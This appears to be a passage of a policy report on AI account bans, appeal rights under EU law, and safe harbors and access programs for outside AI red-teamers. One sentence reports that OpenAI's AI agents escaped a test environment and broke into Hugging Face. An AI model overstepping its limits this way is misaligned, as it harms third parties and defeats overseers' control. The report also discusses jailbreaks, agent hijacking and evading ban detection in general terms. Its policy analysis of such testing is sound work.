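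Anthropic's first *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025 and only the aspects of Claude.ai that fall under the law. The overview does not name those aspects. It says that Anthropic has its search provider block certain web addresses. The figures are in a separate template. Because the report covers a different period and only part of one service, readers can't use its figures to check Anthropic's worldwide total of 1.45 million bans for the second half of 2025.

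In its figures, OpenAI counts warnings under the heading for suspending a service, so a reader who took every entry there as a suspension would overestimate how many people lost access. It counts two actions when it removes an item and also closes the user's account.

The DSA's duty to give reasons also probably doesn't cover some common kinds of ban. It applies to restrictions based on information the user provided, whereas a ban for opening an account in an unsupported country, or for using the same payment card as a banned user, is based on something else. Many of the people who complained in November may therefore have had no right to reasons under the DSA, even if they lived in the EU.

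A 2019 EU regulation protects businesses that sell to consumers through an online marketplace or app store. A marketplace that suspends a business must give it reasons, and must usually give it 30 days' notice before ending its access altogether. The regulation could protect a developer who sells an app through an AI company's store, but probably not a bank that buys access to a model for its own security team. The European Commission proposed repealing the regulation in November 2025.

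Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to certain fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. In 2023, an appeal court in Amsterdam applied these rules to Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed for suspected fraud, and found that the human involvement had been little more than symbolic. Those drivers had lost their income. A freelance programmer who can't work without Codex might have a comparable claim, but someone who used ChatGPT for recipes almost certainly would not. Banned users also keep their right under the GDPR to a copy of their personal data.

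In February 2026, the European Commission announced that platforms had overturned nearly 50 million moderation decisions in two years under the Digital Services Act (DSA), according to Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years to challenge*. This suggests that companies correct many mistakes when users have a legal right to complain. However, platforms make an enormous number of decisions about individual posts, so the total doesn't show how often they are wrong, and the pattern may not apply to AI accounts.

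### Would reasons help people evade the monitors?

Developers can object that explanations teach offenders how to avoid detection. If a company tells a spammer that it found 40 accounts because they all used one payment card, the spammer will use 40 cards next time. This is a real danger with groups like the ones that copied Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts, since they can sacrifice some accounts to learn the detection rules.

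This is a good argument for hiding the method of detection, but a weaker one for hiding the accusation. A company can tell a user that it banned them for writing malware without revealing which classifier flagged them or its threshold. Someone who was writing malware learns almost nothing from this, but an honest analyst learns that they should send proof of their job. Skilled evaders can also learn a lot without any explanation by using several accounts in different ways and seeing which ones get banned.

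The categories have to be specific to be useful. The television researcher could not tell from "cyber abuse" whether OpenAI objected to the reverse engineering, the publication or something else. ITIF's *EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act* (2025) found the same weakness in the reasons that online platforms give under European law. It recommends that regulators replace vague phrases such as "scope of platform service" with clear categories, and make companies specify whether they acted under a law or their own terms.

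Bans based on links between accounts are the hardest to explain safely. An honest user who bought a second-hand laptop may need to know that the device caused the ban, but a reseller wants the same information. A company could tell the user only that it had linked them to a banned account and invite them to verify their identity. This would let an honest person regain access without revealing what linked the accounts, but it would burden people who have good reasons not to hand over an identity document.

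Under a narrow exception, the DSA does not require a company to give reasons for removing deceptive commercial material spread in high volume, which includes much ordinary spam. A developer could adopt a similar policy everywhere, explaining its decisions by default but withholding details from operators of large networks of fake accounts. It might also delay an explanation when it has referred someone to the police.

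Developers have less reason to keep the grounds for a removal secret in a trusted access scheme than on an open service, because a removed member can't easily open a new account to test what they learned from the explanation. The remaining danger is that an expert who meant harm will use it to avoid detection at another company.

Deadlines would not reveal detection methods, and they would stop a temporary suspension from becoming permanent through neglect. Their cost might be reasonable. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per case and works 900 hours in six months, Anthropic would have needed about 74 reviewers to read all 398,000 appeals in early 2026, and about 2,100 to check all 11.4 million bans in advance. Human review after an appeal is therefore much more practical than human review before every ban, at least for accounts on general release, though a scheme with a few hundred organisations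 could afford both.

When a developer has to keep its evidence secret, an outside reviewer could examine the conversations and the detection method in confidence, hear the user's explanation and tell the user only the result. A program for security researchers might use a small panel of experienced testers, who would recognise routine work that a general support agent could mistake for an attack. To protect users' privacy, the panel should see a case only when the user asks for a review. The developer would also have to trust the panel with information that attackers want, and users might doubt the panel's independence if the developer chose and paid its members.

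## What conduct rules do to outside researchers

A researcher testing whether a model will write ransomware has to ask it for ransomware, so honest testing looks like misuse to a classifier and perhaps to a reviewer. Looking at the whole account, which usually helps a developer recognise a false alarm, makes a mistake more likely here because a thorough tester sends hundreds of forbidden requests and tries new wording whenever the model refuses.

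A developer has an interest in what outside researchers find, since a test that exposes a flaw may embarrass it or help somebody sue it. If it suspends a researcher for breaking the usage policy, other people can't easily tell whether it wanted to prevent misuse or stop the research.

The artist Reid Southen and the scientist Gary Marcus reported in January 2024 that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". According to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account used for the tests, without warning or justification. The suspensions cost hundreds of dollars in lost fees, and Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to start again. Midjourney warned in its terms of service that if anyone knowingly infringed copyright and cost the company money,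 "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Southen is one of the paper's 23 authors, so this is one side's account.

### The 2024 safe harbor proposal

Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers to adopt a safe harbor, a promise not to suspend or sue researchers who test a system in good faith and follow set rules. The US Department of Justice had already announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but it was unclear how far this covered someone who gets a chatbot to produce hate speech.

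Under the legal half of the proposal, the developer would promise not to sue researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised use of a computer, or under the part of US copyright law that forbids getting around technical protections. It would also waive any terms of service that prohibit the research. If somebody else sued a researcher, the developer would make it known that the work was in good faith. These commitments would not prevent a criminal prosecution. Generating certain images is a crime in some places even as part of a test, and only a government can make an exception.

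The technical half of the proposal protects researchers' accounts. The developer would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers, offer a transparent appeal when it did, and restore the accounts of those it had wrongly penalised. It would also promise not to limit research on the grounds that the results might hurt the company.

In return, researchers would test only the systems the developer had listed, avoid harming users or destroying data, and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Longpre and colleagues consider it most important that the developer not decide alone who acted in good faith. Otherwise, a company could withdraw the protection from anyone whose findings it disliked.

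"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that researchers lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, most often at Midjourney, but withholds most of the details to keep people anonymous. It also describes self-censorship. Many researchers wait to see what happens to whoever goes first. Some may choose milder attacks, test text instead of more provocative images, or share their findings only with close contacts. Much of the testing was on Meta's Llama 2, partly because researchers could run it on their own computers without risking an account.

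This evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so it can't establish how common these experiences were. The authors acknowledge leaving out people whom the rules had deterred from testing at all, which would make the problem look smaller than it is. But people who had lost accounts had more reason to join the effort, which could make it look larger. The authors also described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax.

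If some testers avoid the most dangerous requests because they fear a ban, the absence of published attacks is poor evidence that the safeguards work.

### Would criminals pose as researchers?

Anyone can claim to be doing research, so a safe harbor could give criminals an excuse. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection would depend on what people did, not who they said they were. Someone who claimed it would have to show afterwards that they had followed the rules, which a person who had used a flaw against a victim could not do.

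Judging a researcher's good faith after the event works well for lawsuits, because courts review evidence after the event anyway. It is less convincing for decisions about suspending accounts. A developer that sees someone extracting instructions for a biological weapon has to decide immediately whether to suspend their account. If it leaves the account open and a panel finds six months later that the person acted in bad faith, that person will still have the instructions.

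The paper's other proposal is to have an independent body vet researchers in advance. A university or nonprofit would approve its own researchers and give them access through its own API key, so the developer could trace any misuse to the institution, which would be responsible for it. The paper suggests that the National AI Research Resource, a US public program that gives researchers computing power and AI credits, could help choose the first partners. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data.

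An institution that is held responsible for misuse may turn away the risky tests that most need doing. The arrangement also suits a professor better than an independent artist like Southen. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that companies might accept only a few partners and exclude their critics. They propose that developers unwilling to share the decision publish their selection criteria, set a deadline for replying to applicants and give a reason for every rejection.

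### What developers promised by late 2026

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that the 2024 paper assessed seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection. OpenAI had responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbor to academic research on model safety, though the authors thought the scope was still ambiguous. By July 2024, OpenAI was promising safe harbor for "model issues research" that followed the policy of its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws.

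OpenAI added a Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Outsiders can now earn money by reporting ways to evade suspensions and bans, or hidden text that hijacks an AI agent, if the hijacking works at least half the time. The program does not cover jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) unless they create a direct path to harm that OpenAI can fix. OpenAI tests some jailbreaks in private campaigns instead.

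In July, OpenAI (2026) turned its private biology campaign into an ongoing program and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Testers look for one jailbreak that defeats a biosafety challenge OpenAI sets in advance. A fixed challenge makes honest testing easier to recognise, because the developer knows which forbidden answers testers will try to get. It also lets OpenAI control both who does the testing and which questions they use.

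Anthropic offers a narrower safe harbor. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* rules out legal action against people who look for ordinary security flaws in good faith, but excludes red-teaming and adversarial testing of the company's models. Anthropic's May 2026 bug bounty policy does not protect this testing either. In both policies, Anthropic invites people to email it about jailbreaks but does not promise to protect the testing needed to find one. Both also leave the question of good faith to Anthropic's "sole determination", the condition that Longpre and colleagues had objected to two years earlier. The safe harbor clauses cover lawsuits and do not mention suspensions.

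HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other organisations, published the closest thing to a common standard in January 2026. Customers that adopt its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* (HackerOne, 2026) commit to treating good-faith research as authorised, exempting it from conflicting terms of service, and not suing or reporting the researcher. The statement covers research into any "unintended outcome", which is broad enough to include harmful answers as well as security flaws. It does not explicitly rule out suspending a researcher's account, though the exemption from the terms of service would remove the usual grounds for doing so.

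HackerOne's standard for good-faith AI research is voluntary, and the company's announcement did not name any company that had adopted it. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* contrasts the standard with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which have generally kept tighter control of outside testing. Anthropic runs its bug bounty through HackerOne but uses its own wording.

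### Applying for research access

Researchers who want permission in advance can apply to a research access scheme. Some schemes give credits to spend on a model, and others give seats, which are accounts for members of a laboratory. Applicants usually have to describe a project or prove that they belong to an eligible institution. OpenAI also has a network of outside red-teamers, whom it selects by application. It chooses which of them to hire for each test, and some work as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop.

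Developers often limit what participants can publish. Researchers must sign a non-disclosure agreement to join the program that pays for jailbreaks of Anthropic's models, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. In its ordinary bug bounty, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for its written confirmation. A delay gives the company time to fix a flaw before attackers learn about it, but a company that sets itself no deadline can delay publication of an embarrassing finding indefinitely.

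OpenAI set stricter terms after its AI agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions that they and OpenAI had agreed on in advance. They learned more than anyone could have from outside, but they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

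### Ten academic programs and one university

*After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) is the most detailed survey of academic schemes. Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, collected the public terms of 15 schemes giving academics access to advanced AI, as they stood on September 19, 2026. Ten met the study's criteria: they offered advanced models or computing power for AI, were open to academic or nonprofit researchers, published their terms, and were still taking applications or planned to. Three of the other five had passed their deadlines, and two offered general cloud computing without mentioning AI. Of the ten that qualified, OpenAI or Anthropic ran six, universities or groups of universities ran three, and the last was the National AI Research Resource.

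An AI model then read the terms twice, and both times answered the same ten questions about each program. Neither pass had access to the other's answers.

| Finding from the public terms | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|
| Program stated who could apply | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Did not state how long access lasts | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Gave no measure of use or outcomes | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
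| Did not state who is liable for use or for added members | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Did not make clear that a researcher could start the intended work without further action by their institution | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The four programs that gave a duration all set a standard term of one year, though Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program allows only about six months for high-risk work. Where liability is unclear, a professor may not know whether one student's flagged requests could end the whole laboratory's access.

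Lavinda also followed one award through an unnamed US university. As lead researcher, Lavinda had received 25 seats for a scientific team. The university's policy required staff to contact the IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. Lavinda asked whether supervised students could use the seats with public or non-restricted data, and the system opened a ticket. After 18 days nobody had given a substantive reply, and the university still had not answered when the study came out. The developer could count the seats as awarded, although the team did not yet have permission to use them as planned.

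Eighteen days is not very long for a university to review a contract, and the person waiting also wrote the study. The case shows that an award can get stuck this way, but not how often it happens.

The survey's results vary in reliability. The two passes agreed for all ten programs on whether a document gives a duration, which is easy to check. They agreed for only five on whether an award leads straight to permitted use, which requires interpretation. Cohen's kappa for this second question was 0.275, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Even when the two passes agree, both can be wrong, because similar models can make the same mistake.

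Ten programs are also too few to support general percentages. Even if they had been a random sample from a much larger number, finding six that gave no duration would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The sample wasn't random, and most of the programs were American. The study is better evidence about these particular programs, especially the six run by OpenAI and Anthropic, though private contracts may include terms that the programs' websites omit. None of the ten questions covered publication rights or the grounds for ending access, so the study can't establish how much power the developers keep over their critics.

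Lavinda had expected many hidden requirements for institutions, but both passes found only three across all ten programs. Lavinda reports this failed prediction openly, which makes the study more credible. The failed prediction also means that Lavinda chose to emphasise what happens after an award only once the results were in. The proposed remedy, which would take little effort, is for programs to publish what share of awards researchers use, how long they take to start, and whether the work is still going after, for example, 90 days.

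### One leak and one lockout

Programs for outside researchers can fail when the developer keeps too little control or uses too much. In February 2023, Meta offered its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, who received its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and could run it on their own computers. Within about a week, somebody had posted the weights on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) attributes the leak to human and technical errors made worse by inadequate protection.

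Meta had screened applicants for the original LLaMA weights, but once the weights leaked, removing the person responsible would have achieved nothing, because anyone could download them without applying. A program that hands out weights needs every member to keep them safe. Yet researchers liked Llama 2, the openly released successor, because Meta could not take it away from them, which is also why the leak was irreversible.

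In August 2021, Facebook (now Meta) disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University's Ad Observatory, who studied political advertising on the site. Volunteers had installed a browser extension that copied the adverts Facebook showed them. Facebook argued that this broke its data collection rules and threatened users' privacy, and it cited a privacy order from the US Federal Trade Commission. The commission replied that the order did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

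Facebook had a duty to protect its users' data. But it was also the subject of the research, and no independent body weighed the privacy risk against the value of the work before the researchers lost their accounts. An AI developer has even more power over its critics, as Longpre and colleagues point out. People can see many social media posts without the company's help, but using the leading AI models usually requires an account, and the models' answers to other users are private.

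### The RUSI framework

Hurel and colleagues wrote their framework for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all. Google supported the project. It covers outside evaluation of models whose weights the developer keeps private, and it uses three levels of access:

| Level | What an evaluator can do |
|---|---|
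| Black-box | Send requests and read the answers, with basic documentation |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal data, such as the probability of each word, and train the model further on chosen examples |
| White-box | Inspect everything, including the weights and training data |

The framework then rates how much each type of access would help someone steal the model, disable its safeguards or cause other harm. Permission to change a model's internals is rated the riskiest overall. Ordinary requests are among the safest, but they still carry a medium risk of theft because a competitor can use the answers to train a copy.

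For each risk, the paper lists protections and who should provide them, either the developer alone or both sides. Evaluators could inspect weights inside a secure environment that blocks exports, which would have made the LLaMA leak much harder. Credentials would expire automatically, so a program would have to state how long access lasts. Evaluators who found a dangerous capability would have to tell the developer within an agreed number of hours.

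Shared levels of access would also make vague promises more specific. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving outside evaluators "sufficient access", but the code does not define this. Evaluators don't always need the deepest level. In simulations, Goyal and colleagues found that additional queries and computing power improved estimates of a model's bias more than deeper access did. But access to the model's internals was decisive in catching a developer that presented the model's answer to one question as its answer to another. A company that wants to keep its weights secret could therefore offer more queries instead of deeper access for some audits, but not for audits of its own honesty.

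The risk ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. They want developers and evaluators to collect data on real incidents and use it to revise the ratings. Until then, a medium rating is a reason to take precautions but doesn't estimate how often something goes wrong.

The framework does less to prevent a repeat of the New York University case. It lists safe harbor provisions for good-faith research among the terms a contract might include, but does not specify who would judge good faith or whether the developer could suspend an evaluator before that judgment was made. It also assumes that the developer and the evaluator have a formal agreement. An uninvited tester like Southen would still depend on the developer's terms of service.
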